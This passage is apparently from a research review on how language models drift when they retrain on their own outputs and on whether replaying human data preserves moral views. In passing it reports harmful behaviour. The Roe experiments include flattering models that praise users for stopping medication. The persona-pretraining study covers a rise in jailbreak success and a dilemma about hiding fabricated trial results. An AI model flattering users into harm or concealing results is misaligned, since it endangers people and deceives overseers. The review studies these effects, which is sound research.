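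Suppose 30% of people think an act is wrong and the archive contains 100 verdicts on it. The share of "wrong" verdicts in the archive will typically be off by about 4.6 percentage points. If that share happens to be 25%, replaying the archive will pull every later model towards 25%. Collecting 100 new verdicts in each of nine further rounds would bring the total to 1,000 and reduce the typical error to 1.4 points. New data can also cover cases that didn't exist when people built the archive, such as an AI system that uses software tools on someone's behalf.

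To get the full benefit of human data, developers need to know which items people wrote. Turgeman and Tirer considered a pool of a million items in which 90% to 95% of the new items are synthetic. They calculated that if nobody can tell the human and synthetic items apart, the pool estimates the mean about as well as a thousandth of its human items would alone. Developers who build moral datasets usually know who wrote each item, so they can protect the value of the human data with little effort by keeping that label.

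New samples don't fix a biased collection method. Wang and colleagues proved that if every round draws its human data from the same biased source, the model converges to that source instead of the developer's intended population. For example, if all new verdicts came from the kind of crowd workers who wrote ETHICS, each round would move the model closer to the views of English speakers in three countries.

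The bias disappears if developers keep improving how they collect the data. If it shrinks like *t*<sup>−*q*</sup>, the smallest of *p*, *h* and *q* limits the speed of convergence. A developer who uses a large share of human data could therefore still make slow progress if recruitment improves slowly. New samples also don't counteract the effect of a judge that selects among outputs, and some supposedly human answers may come from models.

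### What happens to a view held by one person in a hundred?

An archive of 1,000 judgments will contain about ten examples of a view held by 1% of people. Suppose it contains exactly ten, and a developer draws 100 judgments from it at random for a training batch. The chance that the batch contains none of the ten is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 35%

What happens next depends on whether the developer keeps the archive. The table below assumes that the first batch comes entirely from the archive and that models copy the proportions in their data perfectly and sample new verdicts fairly.

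| How the developer builds each later batch | Chance that the tenth batch lacks the view | Can the view come back? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 judgments from the latest model | 84% | No |
| 20 from the archive, 80 from the latest model | About 55% | Yes |
| 100 from the archive | 35% | Yes |
| The whole archive, plus model outputs | 0% | It never leaves |

If developers keep the archive, a view that is missing from one batch can return in a later one. If every batch comes from the archive, the chance that ten batches in a row all miss the view is about 1 in 40,000. With 20% replay, the view can always return, but the average human portion contains only 0.2 examples of it. More than half of the later models would therefore train on no examples of the view, even though its average share across batches stays at 1%. A developer could solve this by reserving one place in every batch for the view, but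 only after recognising it as a distinct view worth keeping.

Real models lose rare material more often than these figures suggest. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators for six rounds on sets of 128 pictures of clothing and bags. Each set combined new real pictures with outputs from the previous model. Bags were the rare category, at 20%, and a run counted as a failure if the share of the most typical bags ended below half its original level.

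| New real pictures, out of 128 | Runs that failed | Forecast if models copied proportions perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 22% |
| 72 | 9% | 4% |

Random sampling therefore seems to explain only about half of the failures, and the rest come from how the models learn. The risk was higher for rarer categories. When bags made up 1.25% to 12.5% of the pictures and each round included 16 to 76 new real ones, the failure rate exceeded 20% in 15 of 16 settings.

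Counting how often a rare category appears can also miss damage within it. When Zhang and colleagues added random variation to the synthetic pictures, with 72 real pictures per round, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the final images as bags. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Borderline pictures had replaced them, because the variation made some clothing look enough like bags to be labelled as such and made some typical bags less typical. Something similar could happen to a minority moral view. A model might call an act wrong as often as before but no longer give the arguments that people who hold that view find most important.

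These losses would probably not affect all groups equally. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports an argument that marginalised communities and speakers of less common languages are often thinly sampled, so collapse may affect them earlier and more severely. A share of human data that is adequate for the majority could then be far too small for these groups.

### From bell curves to moral verdicts

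None of these studies used moral judgments. The math for the mean of a bell curve uses only averages and variances, so it should also apply to the share of people who call an act wrong, as long as models sample their verdicts fairly. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* also assumes fair sampling for its simple language model. The models that Russo and colleagues tested did not sample fairly, so new human data would probably not remove all of their error.

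The regression results apply less well to moral data because, in regression, each case has one correct answer and the variation around it is noise. Low regression error is therefore evidence about the average verdict, but not about how much verdicts vary or whether minority views survive.

The proof by Wang and colleagues covers many common measures of distance between distributions, but cross-entropy and KL divergence do not directly satisfy its assumptions. Language models usually train on cross-entropy, so the proof does not directly apply to most of them. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that the conclusion may hold anyway, at least for general text.

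The results on rare categories probably transfer best, because any model that learns from a small batch can miss what the batch leaves out. Zhang and colleagues trained many models for a single round, measured how each responded to the number of rare examples in its data, and combined those responses to forecast six rounds. In the four settings where they tested the 20% bag category, their forecasts were off by about three percentage points on average. Developers could make similar forecasts using known numbers of dissenting verdicts before starting a long training loop, although a moral view in free text is much harder to recognise than a picture of a bag.

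## Does replaying old text during fine-tuning preserve what it taught?

When a model learns from human-written moral text and then trains on something else, the later training can overwrite what the moral text taught, even if developers never delete that text. Researchers described this problem, now known as *catastrophic forgetting*, as early as 1989. It is a particular risk in continual training, because the weights carry over from round to round.

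In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model that had learned from 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals and scored 60.2% on a test of moral reasoning about animals. Fine-tuning on 5,000 general instructions and answers cut the score to 35.7%, while 5,000 programming examples left it about the same, at 65.2%. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote the general examples, so in this case human-written data displaced values taught by synthetic data. In a related experiment in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that the advantage from such texts disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. They suggest that values taught this way may need explicit protection.

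Developers usually protect earlier learning with *replay*, which means mixing old examples into the new training data or penalising the model when its predictions on old text change. The method comes from research on *continual learning*, which trains one model on a series of tasks. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) reports that mixing stored experience with new experience almost eliminated forgetting in reinforcement learning. In 2022 OpenAI used a version of replay for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning on human preferences had made the model worse at some standard language tests, and mixing in updates on pretraining text greatly reduced the decline. *MoralDial* (2022) used replay to preserve ordinary conversation skills during moral training, by adding everyday conversation to the training data.

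### The combined loss

Replay adds a second loss to the one that fine-tuning already tries to reduce:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on replayed data

The weight λ controls how much the old material counts. When λ is zero, training is ordinary fine-tuning. A very large λ keeps the model's behaviour on the old material almost fixed, but the model may learn the new material more slowly or not fully. Developers who mix old examples into the training set also choose a λ. If a fraction ρ of the examples is old, λ is ρ/(1 − ρ), so a 20% replay share corresponds to a λ of 0.25.

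The replay loss comes in two versions, and the difference matters for moral data. *Next-token loss* is the cross-entropy loss described earlier, applied to the words of the old text. The *KL penalty* measures how far the model's next-word probabilities, at each point in the old text, have moved from those of a frozen copy made before fine-tuning. Suppose a person wrote that an act was "wrong", and the frozen copy gives that word a probability of 10%. Next-token loss pushes the probability up, towards the human verdict, while the KL penalty holds it at 10%.

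When Dierking and colleagues weakened a similar penalty in preference training, the side of a cultural value they were training against became harder to elicit.

Neither version of the loss distinguishes old lessons worth protecting from the rest. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, points out that old values differ from old facts because developers have to decide which values to preserve and which to update. A single λ applies equally to everything in the replayed text, so developers make most of that decision when they choose which text to replay.

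### What replay does for knowledge and skills

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can help a model learn the new task, despite the worry that it takes training time away from that task. They trained models with 150 million weights on general web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction-following examples. They varied the fraction of fine-tuning steps that used general text and shortened the earlier training to keep the total number of steps the same. For all three kinds of data, some replay was better than none. Without replay, the models would have needed 1.87 times as much instruction data to do as well, 1.49 times as much mathematics and 1.09 times as much code.

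Replay helped most when the new kind of data had been rare in the earlier training. Kotha and Liang suggest that it reduces both instability at the start of fine-tuning and overfitting to a small dataset. They also tested Llama 3 models with 8 billion weights, and replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and 2% on questions in Basque. They measured only performance on the new task, so their results show that replay can be worthwhile but not how much forgetting it prevents.

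In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 205 million weights on educational web text, then fine-tuned it on mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning improved its mathematics but made it worse at predicting educational web text. Adding a KL penalty on replayed text, with λ set to 10, prevented most of that decline, and using next-token loss instead did nearly as well.

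They also found, more surprisingly, that replaying text the model had written itself prevented forgetting about as well as replaying the original data. The frozen model generated this text before fine-tuning, at a temperature of 1 and without any stored examples. In a smaller test, a model learned four tasks in turn, including adding and sorting digits. It lost each earlier skill under ordinary training but kept them all when it replayed its own text.

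The result also held for a chatbot model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which the researchers fine-tuned to write Verilog, a hardware description language. They didn't have Llama's original pretraining data, so they compared text Llama had written itself with the public training data of another model, OLMo 3. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text. Next-token loss on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because it taught the model to imitate a new body of text.

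Replay has a limit when a model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on 17,000 tokens of text per weight, nearly all it could absorb. It could then learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, whatever penalty they applied. The same model trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without that loss. Most of their experiments used models with 46 million weights or fewer, which are very small by current standards.

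How much replay a model needs depends on the task. According to *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026), keeping 1% of earlier training data almost eliminated forgetting in small models that learned simple logic problems. But with replay alone, the models still could not combine what they had learned at different stages. Similarly, a model trained on moral data might still give the right verdicts about promises and about privacy but handle a conflict between them badly.

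### Self-written replay preserves the verdicts a model already gives

Preserving what the model currently does is usually the goal for a skill such as addition, but for moral verdicts it is the goal only if the model's verdicts are still close to people's.

Training a model on fair samples of its own verdicts changes nothing on average, whatever the verdicts are. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) gives the general proof. The average update is the gradient of the sum of all the model's probabilities, and that gradient is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The result doesn't depend on what share of people hold each view.

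Suppose 30% of people call an act wrong, and a model that starts out matching them goes through two rounds of fine-tuning. In each round, the new data alone would lower the rate at which the model calls the act wrong by ten percentage points from its level at the start of that round. Developers give the replayed data and the new data equal weight, and the model ends each round halfway between the rates that each would produce alone.

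| Share of answers that call the act wrong | Replaying human verdicts | Replaying the latest model's own verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| After round 1 | 25% | 25% |
| After round 2 | 22.5% | 20% |

Human replay and self-written replay give the same result in the first round, because the model's own verdicts still match people's. By the second round, the verdict is "wrong" in only 25% of the model's replay data, compared with 30% of the human data. If this continued, the model's share of "wrong" verdicts would level off at 20% with human replay but fall five points a round with self-written replay, reaching zero after six rounds. Raising λ from 1 to 3 would lift the level under human replay to 26.7% and slow the decline under self-written replay to 2.5 points a round, but not stop it.

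A test that lasts one round can't show whether a method keeps a model close to its human sources or only slows its drift away from them. Most of the experiments by Marek and colleagues involved a single new task.

Human-written text does not solve this by itself, because the KL penalty trains the model to match the frozen copy's prediction rather than the human verdict. If developers make a new frozen copy every round, replaying human cases with a KL penalty would follow the right-hand column of the table. In the Verilog experiment, the KL penalty protected general knowledge much better than next-token loss on unfamiliar text, but only next-token loss can pull verdicts back towards people's.

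Developers could instead use the first model as the reference in every round. That would keep the target fixed, but it would also preserve the first model's errors, including its tendency to give minority verdicts too rarely. They could also use next-token loss on human moral data and a KL penalty on everything else, which seems sensible but remains untested for moral verdicts.

The choice of self-written text matters too. Marek and colleagues had Llama write its replay text by giving it only the marker that opens a document. Its outputs began like a medical trial report, an article about Cinderella and a Python program. Text like this probably contains few verdicts on contested dilemmas, so a penalty on it might not stop those verdicts from changing.

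Whether replaying a model's own text keeps the model from changing depends on how that text is sampled and how many times the model trains on it. Sumit and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions. The entropy of its answers fell by 60% over four rounds. Most of the drop came from training on each answer twice, and the rest came from a common sampling setting that cuts off about the least likely 5% of the probability at each word. When they sampled without the cut-off and trained on each answer once, the entropy stayed flat, but they tested this in only one run. With the cut-off, a verdict that a model gives less than 5% of the time may never appear in its replay data.

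When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of the model's answers with reference answers from the trivia datasets, the opposite happened and the model became underconfident. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions, it started out calibrated but ended up with an average confidence 19 percentage points below its accuracy. Replaying human-written text can likewise be expected to change a model as well as protect what it has learned, so developers would need to test the model afterward.

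*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes using self-written replay while adapting a model with 120 billion weights to British culture and the Welsh language. About 22% of the training examples were meant to prevent forgetting, including new outputs from the original model and some of its original training data. The adapted model kept its general abilities, but the tests covered mathematics, instruction following, Welsh, software tasks and harmful requests, not moral disagreement.

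### Has anyone replayed human moral judgments?

No published experiment appears to have replayed human moral judgments during later fine-tuning and then measured whether the model's verdicts, their spread or its reasons stay close to people's. The evidence on replay mostly concerns capabilities, loss and refusals of harmful requests.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports the closest test, which took chat models that had learned to follow a constitution and trained them further on 60,000 chemistry examples. The models then followed the constitution less well and chose the risky option more often in moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can still get the drug. The success rate of attacks meant to get harmful answers also rose, from about 2% to between 20% and 60%.

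Adding 3,000 safety examples from the earlier fine-tuning, about 5% of the new training set, restored most of what the models had lost on all three measures. The attack success rate returned to about 2%. Encouragingly, the improvement extended to dilemmas even though the replayed examples were about harmful requests. This also suggests that replay may have restored the models' general behaviour as assistants more than any particular moral view. In a separate test, raising the share of safety examples in the original fine-tuning from 0% to 60% had little effect on the dilemma results.

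This still did not test human moral data. A model had written the replayed answers, and the researchers counted one option in each dilemma as safe. A model that always chose that option would score perfectly, even if people disagreed about the right choice.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, came closer to using human judgments. They trained a Qwen model on six datasets in turn, two of which contain people's choices between safer and more harmful answers. The table gives the average change in the model's scores on earlier datasets by the end of training:

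| Measure | No replay | Plain replay |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with short phrases in reference answers | −19.1 | −6.3 |
| Longest matching sequence of words | −11.8 | −0.4 |
| Quality as judged by another model | −9.2 | −6.7 |

Replay prevented nearly all the loss on one measure of wording, but only about 28% of the loss in judged quality. Comparing only the text of the answers would have greatly overstated replay's benefit. None of these measures shows whether the model still preferred the answers people had preferred, or how often it expressed a minority view.

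Li and colleagues also developed a more elaborate method that largely eliminated forgetting by these measures. It includes a fixed-size store of old examples that discards the oldest when full. Over many rounds of moral training, that rule would delete the original human data first.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could train a model on the votes in Scruples, then fine-tune it on unrelated material for several rounds while replaying human-written data, the model's own outputs, or nothing. After each round, they could compare the model's verdicts with the original votes.

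### Which examples do models forget first?

Fine-tuning erases some old lessons more than others. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, trained models to respond safely to harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on ordinary tasks with different amounts of harmful data mixed in. They counted a safety example as forgotten if the model later gave a harmful answer to it. When 10% or 20% of the new data was harmful, the models forgot about twice as many examples as when none was. They forgot many of the same examples whether the new task was judging sentiment, solving mathematics problems or sorting news stories.

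The vulnerable examples were often of kinds under-represented in the safety data, and the model's behaviour on them was more sensitive to small changes in its weights. Minority moral views are under-represented almost by definition, so models might forget them first too. But Chen and colleagues measured harmful outputs, and models may not forget rare opinions in the same way they forget how to respond safely to rare types of harmful request.

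Their method for finding vulnerable examples could still be useful. They fine-tuned a model on a substitute dataset as a trial, recorded which examples it forgot, and then gave the vulnerable group extra attention during safety training. Developers could run a similar trial with human moral verdicts and replay the most vulnerable ones more often.

Choosing replay examples by how quickly a model learns them might fail to preserve unusual moral views. *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that models forget late-learned examples first, even with replay. It proposes replaying examples learned at a moderate speed and leaving out the fastest and slowest. This improves average performance, but it would exclude unusual moral views if they are among the slowest to learn.

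In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. In their theory, later training disturbs what a model learned from each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the effects of alignment fade roughly 1,000 times as fast. The derivation treats the datasets as if the model learned them together, so that ratio is a rough guide at best. In their experiments, performance fell quickly at first and then much more slowly as models neared their pretraining behaviour.

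People wrote most pretraining text, so this reversion does not necessarily move a model further from human moral views. It could bring back some of the disagreement that fine-tuning removed, along with the harmful behaviour that developers trained out. These studies measured the harmful behaviour but not the disagreement.

Some new examples make a model revert toward its pretrained behaviour much more than others. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, ranked 15,000 harmless instruction examples by gradient size, which measures how strongly each example would change a model's weights. After they fine-tuned a Qwen model on 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, attacks on it succeeded 18.4% of the time, up from 2.1% before fine-tuning. With 3,000 examples with moderate gradients, the figure was 5.8%. The model trained on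 the largest gradients was also closer to the pretrained model's behaviour, with a KL divergence of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the model trained on moderate ones.

The examples with the strongest push were mainly tasks with very short answers, which clashed with the model's habit of answering at length. Bare moral verdicts, such as the votes in Scruples, are also very short. Replaying thousands of one-word human verdicts could therefore weaken a chatbot's other training, even if it kept the chatbot's verdicts close to people's. Including the reasons people gave might reduce that risk, because the answers would look more like the chatbot's own.

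## Do a language model's values drift when it trains on its own outputs?

A language model's values can drift when it trains on its own outputs. If each model only learns to copy the previous model's answers, a trait that researchers have planted usually persists or fades. The trait grows reliably when every round also trains the model to prefer the newest answers to older ones. However, stereotypes and political leanings that a model picked up in its original training have sometimes grown through copying alone.

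These experiments tracked personas, gender stereotypes, political opinions and stated principles. They are the closest evidence on moral drift, but they don't test it directly because none tracked moral verdicts over many rounds.

### Planting a trait and copying it

Roe and colleagues taught a first model one of seven traits, then trained each later model on its predecessor's outputs. The traits were mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, flattery, contempt for humanity, a habit of giving risky financial advice (which they call misalignment), and pessimism about Nvidia's share price. Of these personas and beliefs, flattery is probably the closest to ethics, because a flattering model endorses whatever harmful plan a user describes.

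Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly the answers to 12 test questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first model's.

In the supervised fine-tuning runs, each round started again from the same Qwen3 or Llama 3 model and trained it on answers from the previous round's model to everyday dilemmas about work, health and money. The largest model had 70 billion weights. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed at about the same level. When there were enough examples at the start, it lasted at least 20 rounds without growing.

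Traits grew mostly in runs with very little data, and small changes stopped the growth. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples and later models on 30 or 40. When the first model was trained on 26 examples, it fell nearly to zero by the sixth round. The researchers then repeated the settings that had produced growth. When they kept the same first model and changed only the later random draws, the trait grew in 43 of 170 repeats. When they also retrained the first model, it grew in one of 170. Most of the growth therefore seems to be due to chance in a particular small sample. However, hopelessness grew in 20 of 30 repeats from the same first model, which suggests that some first models do make growth more likely.

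Training on free-form documents gave a similar result. Models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights wrote documents that continued neutral openings, such as a headline about a science competition, and the next model trained on those documents. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. In the clearest cases, the trait grew when each round used 30 documents but not when it used 50.

A trait that did grow usually ruined the model, which makes accidental growth easy to notice. One superstitious model, for example, ended up answering mainly in emojis. Flattery was an exception, because some models that became more flattering still wrote fluently while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

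### Preferring the newest answers

The results changed when Roe and colleagues used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one while limiting how far the model moves from a fixed reference model. In each round, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, with no person or judge comparing them. This setup imitates a company that keeps updating a chatbot for users who have grown to like its latest behaviour.

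The main tests trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on 40 to 160 pairs per round. When each round continued from the previous model, bliss and superstitious optimism grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to the top of the scale. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. When each round restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception combined a large training set with a constant learning rate, and its score stopped rising after the second round.

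A simplified calculation shows why restarting matters so much. Treat each answer as either showing the trait or not, and measure the gap between the latest model and the initial one in log-odds. Pairs in which both answers show the trait, or neither does, teach nothing about it. In the remaining pairs, the odds that the chosen answer is the one with the trait equal the odds ratio between the two models. Training therefore pushes in proportion to the gap that already exists. If *g* is the size of that push relative to the gap, then:

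continual training: next gap = (1 + *g*) × current gap

restarted training: next gap = *g* × current gap

Suppose the initial model shows a trait in 10% of its answers, the first trained model shows it in 15%, and *g* is 0.5. Five more rounds of continual training would raise the rate to 79%. Five restarted rounds would return it to about 10%. A restarted loop amplifies the trait only if *g* exceeds 1, which takes heavier training in each round, and that fits the one exception. (The formula would also predict further growth there, which the researchers did not see, so it leaves something out.)

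Roe and colleagues found no significant growth when they trained a model continually on its own documents without preferences, so carrying the weights forward was not enough by itself. Taking the rejected answers from the model two rounds back, rather than from the initial model, also amplified superstitious optimism, so a contrast between successive models was enough.

The reference model may matter as much as the weights. In the continual runs, the reference was the previous round's model, so the limit on how far the model could move was reset each round, as it is in replay with a new frozen copy every round. The researchers did not test continual training with the initial model as the reference throughout, so their results cannot separate the two causes.

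No version of the experiment kept human-written data. Language models wrote even the examples used to instill the traits. But the DPO runs did reuse the initial model's answers in every round, labelled as the ones to avoid. A developer who keeps human moral answers and pairs them with preferred model answers would likewise be training against the human data. For future work, Roe and colleagues suggest alternating DPO with supervised training on a fixed, curated dataset, which would come close to replaying human data if people had written it.

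### A gender gap that grew over five rounds

The clearest growth without any preference training comes from a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 occupations. The model then wrote a new set of biographies and trained on them, repeating the process for five rounds.

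The model wrote the biographies in one of two ways. In the *seeded* version, it continued the first 30 tokens of each real biography. In the *few-shot* version, it wrote the whole text, with three real biographies as examples. Each version had a continual run and a restarted one.

To measure bias, the researchers had the model choose between two occupations for each of a set of real biographies. They compared its accuracy for men and women within every occupation and combined the differences into one typical gap, in percentage points. They also calculated a stereotype score from how much the model's probabilities for stereotyped statements varied with gender. In addition, they tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

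| Training | Gender gap | Stereotype score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies, one round | 13.2 | 0.51 | 42.1% |
| Then five seeded rounds, continual | 19.4 | 1.02 | 32.1% |
| Then five seeded rounds, restarted | 17.9 | 0.66 | 39.1% |
| Then five few-shot rounds, continual | 13.5 | 0.71 | 24.6% |
| Then five few-shot rounds, restarted | 18.9 | 0.73 | 37.3% |

In the continual seeded run, the model exaggerated associations it already had. After the human round, it recognised female nurses about 9 points more often than male nurses, and by the end this gap had grown to 43 points. For attorneys, the gap in favour of men grew from 21 points to 49. Restarting removed about 70% of the increase in the stereotype score but only about a quarter of the increase in the gender gap.

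Restarting even left the few-shot model with a larger gender gap than continual training did. But by then the continual few-shot model was doing no better than guessing on MMLU. Its gender gap had risen to 18.8 in the second round and then fallen. Perhaps it fell because the model had lost some of the ability it needed to discriminate.

These figures come from single runs, and some are noisy. For people who work as models, the seeded run's gap went from 21 points in favour of women in the fourth round to 24 points in favour of men in the fifth. Another stereotype test showed the opposite trend, with the share of sentence pairs in which the model favoured the stereotyped sentence falling slightly from 57.8% to 55.6%.

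Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of damage appear. In the first seeded round, the gap rose by 2.7 points while MMLU fell by only 0.2, which supports their conclusion. After that, the order is less clear. In the next two continual rounds, MMLU dropped by more than 6 points while the gap barely changed. The largest increase in the gap came in the fourth round, when the damage was already obvious.

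The researchers' evidence from perplexity is weaker because they measured it on each round's own training data. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 16.1 to 10.6 in the continual seeded run. But a model that trains on increasingly predictable text will score better on that text even if it has become worse at predicting what people write.

In the human-only control, the model trained for five rounds on the original biographies, and its MMLU score fell to 34.6% although it never saw synthetic text. The continual seeded run scored 33.8% after one human round and four synthetic ones. Most of its lost knowledge therefore probably came from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies rather than from the synthetic text. The gender gap, however, was larger in the seeded run, at 20.4 after five rounds compared with 12.6 in the control.

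This is good evidence that, in one small model, human data can keep an association stable while model-written data strengthens it. But the control used only human data, and developers who keep human data usually mix it with model outputs.

The seeded runs come closer to such a mixture. With openings of 30 tokens, people had written nearly half of the average training text in every round, but the gap still grew. The human openings often gave the person's gender and education, while the model wrote much of the career that followed, including the part that connected those details to the career. In moral datasets, too, people often write the dilemmas and a model gives the verdicts. If people write only the dilemmas, keeping the human share fixed may do little to stop the verdicts from drifting.

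### Political lean can grow, shrink or reverse

Roe and colleagues report that *Bias Amplification*, by Ze Wang, Zekun Wu and colleagues, found that the small model GPT-2 became more politically biased when it trained repeatedly on political documents it had written.

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, show why a result from one dataset may not carry over to another. They ran 20 generations of fine-tuning, each starting from one of four base models with 1 to 2 billion weights. After each generation, they added the model's posts and newly sampled human posts to a growing pool, then trained the next model on a sample from that pool. For the political tests, they divided tweets by US senators into left-wing and right-wing halves and mixed them in five proportions. A larger Llama model rated each output from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right).

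When the human tweets were all left-wing or all right-wing, the political lean weakened over the generations. It became stronger when the human tweets were moderately left-wing and reversed when they were moderately right-wing. The models still wrote about politics, but neutral tweets replaced many of the extreme ones.

These changes could all be explained by the loop pulling every model towards the same resting point, somewhat left of centre. Far-left data would then move right and everything else would move left, so whether the loop "amplified" or "reduced" bias would depend on the starting point. The location of the centre is less certain, because it depends on how the Llama judge rates political leaning.

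This kind of pull weakens as the model approaches the resting point. If each model ended up a tenth of the way from its training data to that point, 35% of the original distance would remain by the tenth model under replace, and almost none by the hundredth. Under accumulate, 74% would remain at the tenth model and 59% at the hundredth. Under 20% replay, the distance would level off at 64%, so the human data would keep the model partway between its own tendencies and the values of the people it learned from.

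Kovač and colleagues also varied the share of model-written posts, though they measured quality and variety of meaning rather than opinion. With ordinary tweets, both measures barely changed when a sixteenth of the new posts were model-written. They declined at an eighth and a quarter, but declined little further beyond a half. Some other datasets were much less sensitive to the share of model-written posts.

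Wikipedia text, oddly, lost the most variety at intermediate shares of synthetic text. The researchers suspect that a model learns more readily from synthetic text because it already matches the model's tendencies. They reproduced the pattern in a simulation built on this assumption. If they are right, human data that make up half of a training set may have less than half of the influence.

The study's largest experiment compared 800 subsets of human text. More varied wording was associated with larger losses of quality and variety, and higher-quality text with smaller losses. When the researchers then trained models on Reddit, Twitter and Wikipedia together, only 3 of the 21 significant effects were of one source on the text generated for another. Human moral essays may therefore do little to protect the advice a chatbot gives in conversation, although the study did not test moral text.

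### How far one round can move an opinion

Drift over many rounds depends on what a single round does to the opinions in its training data. *Value Drifts* measured that effect by asking 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and using GPT-4o to label each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

A Llama model with 3 billion weights learned its stance on immigration very early in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of that increase came in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, instead raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points. In both cases the opinions came from an earlier model's answers, in datasets that developers use mainly to teach instruction following.

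Later preference training had little effect because the chosen and rejected answers in ordinary preference data mostly expressed the same values. When the researchers built 9,453 pairs with opposite stances, DPO did change the model's stances, and the change was much larger when the preferred stance was one the model already favoured. This helps to explain why preference training had such a strong effect in the trait experiments, where every pair compared an output from a model with more of the trait to an output from a model with less.

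Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the training data more precisely. They took US survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different most common answers, and built training sets in which one group's answers made up anywhere from 0% to 100%. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using supervised fine-tuning alone or followed by DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), or both.

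All five training routes exaggerated the size of the majority on questions that the training data had covered in different words, though the routes that ended with GRPO did so least. On questions the data had not covered, the models leaned the same way as the data but less strongly. Mixing in general task data did not remove the exaggeration, but having the model reason before answering kept its answers close to the proportions in the data.

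The main measure counted only each model's most probable answer, which exaggerates a majority almost by definition. But the pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities. If developers trained the next model on such answers, the majority would probably grow again, though they did not train further rounds on the models' own answers to test this.

To test whether more training could remove a political lean, researchers started with Llama models that favoured one party to different degrees. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers brought all of them back near the middle. DPO on balanced answers left them close to where they had started, and correcting the strongest leans took a clear majority of opposing answers. The same archive of human opinions could therefore correct a model or leave it nearly unchanged, depending on the training method.

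Opinions also spread through training data that contained no opinions. The researchers took Llama models with a political, religious or educational slant and had them answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or mathematics. They then trained smaller student models only on those answers. For every combination of test, training method and student model, the students leaned the same way as their teachers, even when they came from a different model family. A developer could keep every human moral judgment in the training set and still pass on an earlier model's values through that model's mathematics answers.

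### Models that rewrote their own instructions

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) reports a very different kind of loop, one without training. In 54 runs, six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, could rewrite their own system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. They could test a draft in conversations, adopt it or stop, but they could not change their weights.

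Each model began with an empty prompt. In some runs the researcher set no goal, and in others the researcher told the model to make itself happier or better. The two Claude models ended all 18 of their runs themselves, often after one to three versions. GPT-4o ended only one of its nine, and the researcher let one run continue to version 101.

Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and stayed there through repeated rewriting. The wording changed much more. When GPT-4o tried to improve itself, about 30% of the distinct words in a typical new version of the prompt had not been in the previous one.

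These results describe the text of the prompts, and a model can write that it values honesty without becoming more honest. The stability is also less surprising than it sounds, because the model used the same weights to write and interpret every version. Any values it had learned in training were therefore present at each step. In this way the loop resembles restarted training, though even less can carry over between steps.

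### Why some loops hold steady and others drift

| Experiment | Size of model (weights) | Rounds | Human data in later rounds | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, copying | 1 to 70 billion | Up to 20 or more | None | Planted traits mostly persisted or faded |
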